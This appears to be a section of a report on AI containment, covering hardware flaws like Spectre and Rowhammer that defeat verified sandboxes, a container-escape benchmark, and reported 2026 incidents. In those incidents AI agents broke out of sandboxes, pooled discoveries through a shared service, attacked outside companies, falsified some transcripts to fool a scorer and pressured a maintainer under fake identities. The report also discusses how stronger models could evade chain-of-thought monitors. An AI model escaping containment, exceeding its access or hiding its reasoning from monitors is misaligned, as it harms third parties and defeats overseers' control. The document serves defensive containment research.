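| Instructions run one after another | The processor guesses what comes next, runs ahead and discards wrong guesses, which leave traces | Leaks |
| Timing doesn't matter | Programs share caches, small stores of recent data, so one program can change another's speed | Leaks |
| A bit in memory changes only when something writes to it | Heavy use of one row of memory cells can disturb nearby rows | Corruption |
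| Every instruction works as the manual describes | Chips contain design mistakes, which manufacturers list as errata | Leaks, corruption or crashes |
| The processor stays the same | Manufacturers update its microcode, the built-in code that carries out complex instructions | Any of these |

*The Proof*, an archived page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, warns that the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory.

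A modern processor's list of errata can run to more than a hundred entries. Manufacturers leave many of them unrepaired because they rarely matter, but a few are serious. In 2023, Google researchers disclosed one in recent Intel processors that let a guest virtual machine crash its host. In 2024, a team at CISPA, a German research center, disclosed one called GhostWrite in two processor designs from T-Head, part of Alibaba. It let any program write anywhere in the machine's memory, so even a verified kernel could not have confined a program on those chips. Microcode couldn't repair it, and the only remedy was to switch off a large part of the instruction set.

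Microcode updates let manufacturers repair some errata after selling the chip, but microcode has bugs of its own. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, traced an incomplete security barrier in two Intel core designs to a microcode bug. A proof about a processor would therefore apply to only one version of its microcode.

### Leaks and corruption

A leak lets code inside the box read data it shouldn't see, while corruption lets it change data it shouldn't be able to, and can remove the barrier altogether. Rowhammer, named in the title of *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks: The Case of Rowhammer* (2026), is a corruption flaw. The bits it flips can alter page tables, which record the memory each program may use.

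A leak gives the system more information, but it still has only the channels its operators allow. The leak can help it escape only if it reveals a secret that grants further access, such as an administrator's password or the key that authorises changes to the network filter. Leaks are often slow, but these secrets are small enough to copy quickly. OODA Loop's *VMScape* describes a 2025 attack in which a guest read the host's memory at 32 bytes per second. Copying 64 gigabytes at that rate would take about 63 years, but copying a 32-byte key would take one second once the attacker had found it. The researchers extracted disk encryption keys in about 18 minutes.

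Programs that have no permitted channel between them can also communicate through shared hardware, as in Lampson's example of a program that signals through the machine's load. Two AI systems contained separately on one machine might communicate this way, which would matter if one had wider permissions than the other.

Most hardware flaws aren't enough to let an AI system escape. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in one month's announcements from Intel and AMD, but many were in graphics drivers and other software. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers three flaws that Google rated medium severity, and neither Google nor AMD reported any attacks using them. Criminals have little reason to use a hardware flaw while software flaws are easier to exploit, but an AI system confined by verified software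 might have no easier option.

### Speculative execution since the 1990s

Since the mid-1990s, processors have saved time through speculative execution, which means predicting which way a program will branch and running the instructions on that path early. In January 2018, several research teams disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two ways that speculative work could reveal secrets even after the processor discarded it. Meltdown mainly affected Intel chips and let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. Spectre affected nearly every fast processor and let one program cause another to leak its data.

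The repair for Meltdown has lasted well, although a related flaw, Foreshadow, appeared seven months later and let guests on Intel machines read the host's memory. Spectre has been much harder to repair because it comes from the guessing itself. Manufacturers can't remove guessing without making their chips far slower, so they restrict some guesses and erase or separate the records the processor uses to guess.

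In the table, a flaw's age is the time since the first affected chips or defenses appeared.

| Made public | Finding | Age of flaw | Defense that failed | How long it had lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Meltdown and Spectre | About 22 years | None | – |
| July 2022 | Retbleed, on Intel and AMD | About 7 years | Software that avoided risky guesses | 4.5 years |
| October 2024 | Faulty barrier on Intel | About 3 years | Erasing records between programs | About 3 years on these chips |
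| May 2025 | Training Solo, on Intel | About 6 years | Separate records for guests and host | About 6 years |
| September 2025 | VMScape, on AMD and older Intel | About 8 years | Separate records for guests and host | About 7 years |
| August 2026 | Interrupt injection, on AMD | About 3 years | Cleaning records just before use | About 3 years |
| November 2026 | Leaks on AMD's Zen 5 chips | About 2 years | AMD's assurance that Zen 5 was safe | 16 months |

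Spectre and Meltdown went unnoticed for about 22 years, and then researchers found new variants every few years or even months. They found them because they had learned where to look, not because the chips got worse in 2018. The same thing happened with old software once AI tools arrived.

The findings from 2025 bear most directly on containment because they involve attacks that cross the boundary between guest and host. VUSec's *Training Solo* reports two hardware flaws that completely broke the separation on some Intel chips, along with attacks that read kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes per second. At that rate, reading 64 gigabytes takes about six weeks. The VMScape attack affected the common combination of KVM and QEMU. Its researchers' abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, says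 that existing hardware defenses had dealt with only the most obvious case. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing mitigations could also stop the new attack, and Linux developers released patches that applied these hardware protections where they had been missing.

Interrupt injection undermined an assumption behind many of the defenses built since 2018. *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (Gordon, 2026) reports that MIT researchers read protected memory on an AMD machine at about five bytes per second and copied its password file in half of their attempts. One of Intel's built-in protections stopped the attack on one generation of chips but failed on another, so a chip that has the protection may still be vulnerable. A fix that looks workable on AMD might make the attack more reliable on Intel.

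A month later, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) described a Spectre attack that leaked eight bytes per second from a modern Intel machine with all its mitigations on. The chip manufacturers said software should deal with it, and the Linux developers and Oracle added defenses.

These cases can't be used to estimate the average lifetime of a fix, because the table lists only fixes that failed. They do show that a fix can fail after several years of expert attention, so five years without a known failure is weak evidence that a repair will hold for the next twenty-five.

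### Rowhammer since 2014

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the machine must refresh it many times a second. If a program accesses one row of cells repeatedly between refreshes, cells in neighboring rows can lose enough charge to change value. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel made this flaw, now called Rowhammer, widely known in 2014. They caused errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and the oldest module with errors dated from 2010. By March 2015, Google's researchers had used the flaw to take control of Linux from an ordinary program.

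| Made public | What failed | How long it had lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Ordinary DDR3 memory | 4 years from the oldest flawed module | Bit flips |
| November 2018 | Error correction on DDR3 | 4 years after the flaw became widely known | Undetected bit flips |
| March 2020 | Extra refreshing built into DDR4 | 5 to 6 years | Bit flips in 13 of 42 modules |
| November 2021 | The same defense in DDR4 | About 7 years | Bit flips in all 40 modules tested |
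| September 2025 | Improved refreshing in DDR5 | About 4 years | Control of a desktop computer |
| August 2026 | Error correction on NVIDIA graphics cards | 13 months | Control of the host |

DDR5 computer memory had seemed much better than its predecessor, DDR4, at resisting Rowhammer attacks, and Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) note in *Phoenix* that it is more resistant in everyday use. Their attack nevertheless worked on all 15 modules they tested, and SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that it took control of a machine in under two minutes. The modules dated from 2021 to 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*. All came from SK Hynix, and the researchers tested them on one AMD platform, so the result may not carry over to every server.

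Manufacturing progress makes the problem worse, because denser chips have smaller cells packed closer together. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) reports that a decade ago it took about 140,000 uses of a row to flip a neighboring bit, while estimates for the newest DDR5 chips are around 500. Even harmless programs can exceed that. Replacing a box's memory every few years may therefore improve its defense while also making the chip itself more vulnerable.

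With Rowhammer, a program can deliberately cause the kind of damage that a cosmic ray causes by accident. If the guest and the kernel share a vulnerable memory module, the guest might change the kernel's own tables even though every line of the kernel is correct. In the Poisson model, such a box starts with at least one usable flaw, whatever the proofs establish about its software. The same flaw could defeat a container, a virtual machine and a hypervisor together because all three rely on the same memory, and this kind of common cause makes layers less valuable than they seem.

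Graphics cards have gone through the same cycle faster. After researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA card in 2025, NVIDIA recommended error correction, which stopped it. In April 2026, another attack took control of the host by combining flipped bits with flaws in NVIDIA's driver (The Hacker News, 2026). *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account that it worked even with the IOMMU on. The seL4 box in the previous section relied on the IOMMU to keep its network card away from other memory.

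The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that by August the Toronto team had also defeated error correction. The attack was on workstation cards. The data-center cards that run the largest AI models generally use another kind of memory, so the attack doesn't show that they are vulnerable.

In a day of attacking one section of the card's memory, the researchers caused 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. Each of the 11 stopped all work on the card until someone reset it. If both kinds of error arrive at random in that ratio, the first would be a detected one about 92% of the time, so operators who shut the box down at the first detected error would stop most attacks before they succeeded. That figure rests on a single missed error, but it suggests that detection may be more useful against this attack than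 against leaks, which needn't cause any errors.

### Why hardware flaws last longer than software flaws

Developers can send out a software patch within hours, but they can't replace a processor remotely. Microcode updates can change some of a processor's behavior. Memory chips have no comparable repair mechanism, so a flaw in their design usually remains until someone replaces the chip. Cloud companies keep servers for about six years, so a containment system that runs for thirty years would go through roughly five generations of hardware.

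New designs take years to reach customers. The industry's main answer to Rowhammer is a system that counts how often each row of memory is used and requests a pause before bits in neighboring rows can flip. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, published the specification in 2024, ten years after the flaw became widely known. According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, current DDR5 systems still lack this protection. They rely instead on extra refreshing and error correction, which Google found insufficient. Google also concluded that encrypting memory does little against Rowhammer unless the system can detect changes to the encrypted data.

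Even a repair that needs no new chips can involve several companies. To fix the leaks in AMD's Zen 5 processors, operators who run their own servers need new firmware from one supplier and an updated operating system from another. In mid-November 2026, most supported versions of Debian still lacked a fix for the newest of the three leaks. Google's cloud customers had to stop and restart their virtual machines, because rebooting the guest operating system wasn't enough. AMD warned that the fix might slow the machine, which gives operators a reason to delay it or leave it off.

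Fewer people can find hardware flaws, too. Manufacturers keep most of their designs secret, and Phoenix needed purpose-built test boards to work out how the memory's defense operated. Secrecy delays both attackers and the people checking the defense. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) uses a better standard, under which a Rowhammer defense must hold against an attacker who knows everything about it except its random numbers. Few of the defenses in the tables could have met that standard when they went on sale.

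### Putting the barrier on a separate machine

Operators can avoid most of this by running the AI system and the barrier on separate computers. In the seL4 example, the network filter could run on a second computer with its own processor and memory. A leak on the first machine would then reveal only what was already in the box, and an AI system that used Rowhammer to take over the whole machine would still have to get through the filter.

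Nearly all of the attacks in this section require the attacker to run code on the vulnerable chip. The filter's computer would only receive data, not run the AI's code, so attackers would have far fewer ways to attack it. The protection isn't complete, because attackers can also cause bit flips remotely, as *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* notes. Guillotine applies a similar idea within one machine, but it needs custom chips.

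The cost depends on what the operators want to keep apart. Suppose 1,000 coding agents need four processor cores each. They would fit on 32 servers with 128 cores each, while complete separation would take 1,000 small computers. If the operators can accept that agents on the same server might read or alter each other's work, they need only the 32 servers and separate filters. They couldn't accept that risk if they used one agent to check another.

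Even a machine with no cable to the outside emits radio waves. In 2024, Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University measured data leaving an air-gapped computer this way at up to 1,000 bits per second, and at lower rates as far as seven meters away. Distance and shielding can block the signal, but they don't stop people from carrying infected drives across the gap.

### Simpler processors

A processor that never executes instructions speculatively can't leak data through speculative work it discards. The Raspberry Pi computers on sale in January 2018 had processors too simple to be vulnerable to Spectre or Meltdown. Such processors are slower, which matters for an agent that compiles and tests large programs but hardly matters for a small filter.

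A processor that seems simple can still be vulnerable, however. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found all the major Spectre variants on chips from SiFive and T-Head, although many people had assumed that RISC-V's simpler design made it safe. Existing software defenses don't transfer directly, because RISC-V chips vary so much. One of the affected designs, T-Head's C910, also had the GhostWrite erratum. Even a chip that runs instructions in their original order can be vulnerable if it speculates, as WikiChip's *CVE-2017-5715* explains. A simpler processor also doesn't protect against Rowhammer, which occurs in the memory.

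### Time protection in seL4

An operating system normally stops programs from using each other's memory, but it doesn't stop them from affecting each other's speed. In 2019, seL4 researchers added "time protection" to an experimental version of the seL4 kernel. It gives each group of programs its own part of the shared cache, clears the processor's smaller internal stores when it switches between groups, and makes each switch take the same length of time. As a result, each group has less cache and switching is slower.

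The kernel can clear only what the processor has a mechanism for clearing. In 2021, a team that included researchers from ETH Zurich and the seL4 group tested this limit on a simple open-source RISC-V processor. Software alone couldn't close the leaks. Adding one instruction that cleared the processor's internal stores closed all five channels they tested and required negligible extra hardware. But only chip designers can add such an instruction, and most laboratories buy their processors from companies whose other customers care more about speed.

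### Memory protection in hardware

CHERI, which researchers at Cambridge and SRI International began developing in 2010, makes the processor check how programs use memory. An ordinary pointer is just a memory address. A CHERI pointer also limits how much memory a program can reach through it and what the program can do there. Hidden tags prevent programs from forging pointers. Microsoft estimated that CHERI would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to it in 2019.

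CHERI would make the unproved drivers and monitors around a verified kernel much safer. It requires new processors and rebuilt software, and its larger pointers take up more memory. Arm produced a prototype called Morello in 2022, but ordinary servers don't have this protection. CHERI targets memory mistakes in software, and most of curl's vulnerabilities in 2026 were not of that kind. Like seL4, it assumes that memory keeps what programs store in it, so it doesn't fix Rowhammer. It also doesn't remove timing leaks by itself.

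### Proofs about chips

Chip designers already prove some things about their chips. In 1994, an error in the Pentium's division circuit cost Intel $475 million, and the company later replaced much of its testing of arithmetic circuits with formal verification. Those proofs show that a circuit gives the right answer, but not whether its timing leaks information.

Researchers have begun to prove facts about timing as well. In 2023, a European team wrote a precise description of what three open-source RISC-V processors could leak and checked the designs against it, though all three were tiny compared with a server processor. *SpecIBT* (2026) proves that a software defense protects against a class of Spectre attacks. It notes that such attacks still sometimes succeed against the Linux kernel after years of work by many developers, often because of implementation mistakes or overly optimistic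 assumptions. A proof can catch implementation mistakes, but it needs a model of the processor's speculative execution, and manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to show that the model is right.

Rowhammer is harder still, because a chip can match its logical design and still have cells that disturb each other. Designers can prove that a counter will act before any row reaches a chosen number of uses, but they have to measure real chips to find what that number should be, and it has fallen with each generation of chips. They can also measure only the effects they know to look for. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes a disturbance in real memory chips that spreads along columns of cells, while defenses against Rowhammer are built to protect neighboring rows.

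## What happened when capable AI systems tested their containers?

Human attackers, or AI systems that searched code on someone's behalf, carried out most of the breaches described so far. A contained AI system starts inside its container and may have weeks to explore it. In 2026, researchers measured how well leading models can escape, and agents at OpenAI escaped without anyone asking them to.

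### A benchmark for container escape

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench, which they describe in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. Each test puts a model in a container with a command line and, in most tasks, full control of everything inside. The container runs in a virtual machine, which holds a file with a secret string outside the container. The model passes if it submits the string, which it should be able to read only by leaving the container. A model that gets out is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers can study real escapes without risking their own computers.

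The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a deliberate weakness. Eight concern the runtime, six the kernel, and four orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to solve them, and two others checked the ratings. The models are told they are in a container and should get out, but not what the weakness is.

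Each model made five attempts at each task. The original models could use 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, and the newer ones 100 million. The table gives each model's overall success rate. For the newer models, this rate is calculated from the number of failures, assuming 90 attempts per model.

| Model | Token limit | Attempts that succeeded |
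|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

(A later passage in the paper also gives 56% for Opus 4.5.) The best of the original models did well at levels 1 and 2, where tasks would take a professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model solved anything at levels 4 and 5. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Its larger token limit may explain part of that gain, since the original models' success rose steadily each time their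 token budget was multiplied. Many of the early attempts cost about a dollar.

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with a crashed sandbox, usually early in the attempt. Operators of a real box would probably notice a crash, but even shutting down permanently at the first crash would have stopped only about one attempt in six.

The researchers put a flaw in every container, so in terms of the Poisson model, the benchmark measures how quickly a system finds a flaw (*r*), not how many flaws a box has (*m*). AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every breakout in the early results used a vulnerability that was already public. The benchmark leaves out hypervisors, hardware and persuasion, and nobody monitors the models or tries to stop them. Even so, a container with a common misconfiguration or a missing patch may last only hours with a leading model inside.

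Scores also depend on whether a model keeps trying. GPT-5.2 stopped before using all its tokens in 92% of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 never did. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as well as lack of skill. Models also found four ways out that the designers hadn't intended, some through mistakes in the outer virtual machine.

Virtual machines have had less systematic testing, but Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an AI agent escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times but did not escape Firecracker in the time allowed.

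### Fifty-four days at OpenAI

In those tests, people told the models to escape, but OpenAI's agents had other tasks when they left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through the internal package service mentioned earlier, which had internet access even though the agents didn't.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The last column shows the number of days since the first unintended internet access through the package service.

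| Date in 2026 | What happened | Day |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission; an internal team noticed some of this around the same time | 0 |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator control of the package service | 31 |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to a test that was still running, and they let it continue | 32 |
| July 5 | OpenAI investigated an outage and took the service offline | 40 |
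| July 6 | A rebuilt service came online | 41 |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access | 43 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | 46–48 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party | 51 |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity; the same day, agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters | 54 |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | 56 |

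The rebuilt service kept the agents off the internet for about 47 hours, but OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests only on July 7, so the service withstood those tests for about a day at most. Once the agents could run code on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI had warnings before the July 5 incident. An internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, and saw an agent using the package service to exchange messages with other agents. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how significant those messages were. In June, responders correctly traced an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests without understanding that agents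 in separate sandboxes were working together.

### Which layers failed?

Several layers of containment failed, but the agents didn't have to break through all of them in order. On July 9, agents in two tests gained full control of the virtual machine beneath their container. One of these agents then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls worked as designed and blocked the attempt, but the agent got around them through the package service.

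The agents got out mainly through previously unknown flaws in the package service. The sandboxes weren't really separate because they all depended on this service, which made it a common cause of failure. It connected the agents to the internet, to each other and to more of OpenAI's internal network, and many research jobs shared the same credentials for it.

The barrier between agents failed most completely. OpenAI invited staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly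 at one week, so they didn't check OpenAI's account of the earlier events or of its response.

On July 19, agents also used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine that ran part of the package service. Both kinds of flaw discussed earlier were therefore present, those nobody knew about and those operators hadn't yet repaired.

Under the definition Babcock and colleagues used in 2016, containment also requires accurate observations of the system inside. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and neither account suggests that they were trying to deceive people.

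Monitoring could have compensated for some of these failures. OpenAI already used AI systems to check many of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run those monitors on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

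### How much did the conditions matter?

OpenAI was measuring the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its products. It later measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. If the same factor applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, up to seven would still have attacked. One agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others, so reducing the number of agents that would attack doesn't reduce the risk proportionally.

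The tests were also offensive by design. In ExploitGym, the benchmark that the agents were working on in July, a model has to turn software flaws into working attacks. An agent in such a test is already looking for weaknesses, and the package service was one of the few things it could reach. But the trouble in May began with ordinary work. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open the linked files, so it tried to reach the internet and failed. Another needed a missing protein database and left a note asking other agents for it. Restricting offensive tests would therefore remove only some of the danger.

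Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of impossibility, because agents also spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the exchange. Operators can teach agents to stop when a task is broken, and OpenAI now says it is doing so, but they can't expect to avoid broken tasks altogether. The spreadsheet task was impossible by accident, and there will be many more such accidents in a container that runs for decades.

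The agents' aim was narrow. On the day of disclosure, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were more interested in learning how the scorer worked. Most already had the answers they needed but believed the scorer would reject those answers as cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

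Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, though many of them recognized that the attack was wrong and outside their task. Some agents refused to take part, and others tried to stop the release of private data, but the group didn't need their cooperation.

Training may have made this behavior more likely. OpenAI found that sandbox probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training reinforced the attempts that led to higher scores. The agents that rebuilt the message exchange in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier exchange and internet access were available. A leak during training can therefore raise the hazard rate of later boxes, even after operators close the leak. The constant hazard rate used earlier does not account for this effect.

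### Escapes disclosed since then

The same unreleased model had also left its sandbox in other OpenAI tests, without breaking into another company. Soon after the July attack, Reuters reported that OpenAI's internal review had found further breaches of containment, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reported two more OpenAI escapes on August 5. AISI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents, though in those cases operators had left access open. In September OpenAI paused training again after another escape.

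Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot may have had similar problems. An OECD incident database entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), also names them, but an AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence about what happened at either company.

Many of the later cases weren't escapes. Fortune (2026) described agents that misused websites, but OpenAI had authorized them to use the web. In September, OpenAI published six cases under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). They included hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). They also included communication between separate environments, which is closer to a failure of containment.

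In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents but that none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed four more. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. By then the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior, most of them from May or June.

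These numbers can't show whether escapes are becoming more common. OpenAI found many of the cases by searching old records, and it changed its disclosure policy during the search. Companies that haven't searched as hard will have fewer cases to report. The delays show that a container can fail months before its operators find out, so a record of how long containers appear to hold will overstate how long they really hold.

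### What carries over to a stronger box?

OpenAI's containment was far from the strongest possible. After the attack, the company removed the package service from this research environment and began requiring small virtual machines for all jobs there. It is adding separate network controls for the sandbox and for the whole cluster, so that one failure shouldn't open a route to the internet. These changes would have closed the main way out in July.

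They also make the box less convenient. Agents that can't fetch software need people to install it in advance, and some research requires outside information. OpenAI still lets some jobs get web pages through a tightly controlled service, with live access in particular cases. The company warns that security guarantees need continual testing because production systems change quickly, and several harmless-looking changes can combine to create a gap. A box may therefore weaken over a few years even if nobody finds a flaw in its original design.

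Even a stronger container would face a very large search for weaknesses. The 1,200 agents that communicated in July could have done up to about 16 agent-years of work in five days. The real figure was lower because many joined late or stopped early, but the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Agents that share discoveries can also combine partial successes that would be useless to any of them alone. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Limiting the number of agents and their running time would reduce the search effort, and strictly separating them would stop them from pooling what they found. Tests of a proposed container should therefore use large groups of agents as well as single ones, and give them enough time to fail in many different ways.

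The July agents mostly got out through ordinary software that their operators had trusted with outside access, so we can learn little from their success about a small, formally verified barrier on a separate machine. But it does show that a capable system will also test the other parts of its container. A verified kernel wouldn't have helped OpenAI much if its operators had still connected the agents to the same package service.

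Cleaning up after a breach is also hard. On July 19, agents based on another unreleased model regained administrator control of the package service, using material that earlier agents had left there. Operators who replace the AI system inside a box would therefore also have to rebuild anything the old system could have changed, as OpenAI did with the affected cluster.

### What would a stronger model do?

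The agents' activity was easy to notice. Their heavy use of the package service caused the outage in early July, and they wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get. A more capable system could cause fewer crashes and attract less attention. If it also stopped writing its plans in readable form, monitors that read chains of thought would be much less useful.

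OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. The agents at Hugging Face took up to 13 hours to spread from one server, so this rule would have left time to intervene. But a stronger system that did the same work 25 times as fast would need only about half an hour, and people would still be deciding whether the alert was real. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would respond sooner but would also make false alarms more disruptive.

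Defenders can also use better models to attack a proposed container before anyone relies on it. OpenAI plans to do this continually. It had tested its sandbox before July, but the agents found flaws in the package service that those tests had missed. The main model was an unreleased research system, so few models available for testing could have matched it.

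## What wears containment down besides broken barriers?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in the package service to reach the internet. In two other cases that came to light that summer, the agents already had internet access. AISI had granted it on purpose in one case, and nobody knew it was there in the other, which involved some tests of Anthropic's models. In both cases, the agents targeted real people and organisations without breaking a barrier.

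### An approved opening at AISI

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure how well models can attack computer systems. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI let the agents use the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

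AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, all between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the ten runs used its model Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
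| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. Agents also left accounts and instructions in public places, where later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token left behind by another lab's agent. Public websites connected these agents much as the package service had connected OpenAI's.

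On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

AISI says this was not a sandbox escape, because it had allowed the agents internet access and none of them tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

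An opening can therefore become dangerous even if nobody changes it. Suppose an opening adds a 0.1% yearly risk when staff approve it, and the risk doubles every year as the models improve. In less than two years, the risk from that opening alone would exceed the 0.35% target for the whole box. If staff reviewed the decision only every five years, they would catch the problem about three years late.

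The test conditions also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents what they could do on the internet. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. If he's right, sensible people following normal practice can still leave an opening in place too long.

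### A connection nobody knew about

After OpenAI disclosed its July attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models got into the systems of three outside organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

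The first search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, so this kind of unintended access had gone unnoticed for about six months before the July review began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. An outside evaluator can notice what a laboratory's own staff miss, but if several laboratories use the same one, its mistakes can cause failures at all of them.

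In one of those mistakes, Irregular invented a company name for a scenario and, when checking it, overlooked a real internet domain with the same name. A test can also become unsafe after its designers finish it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that people constantly register new domains, so a name that was safe last year may belong to somebody now. Irregular wants to recheck its tests before each run, but that will take time, and it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations.

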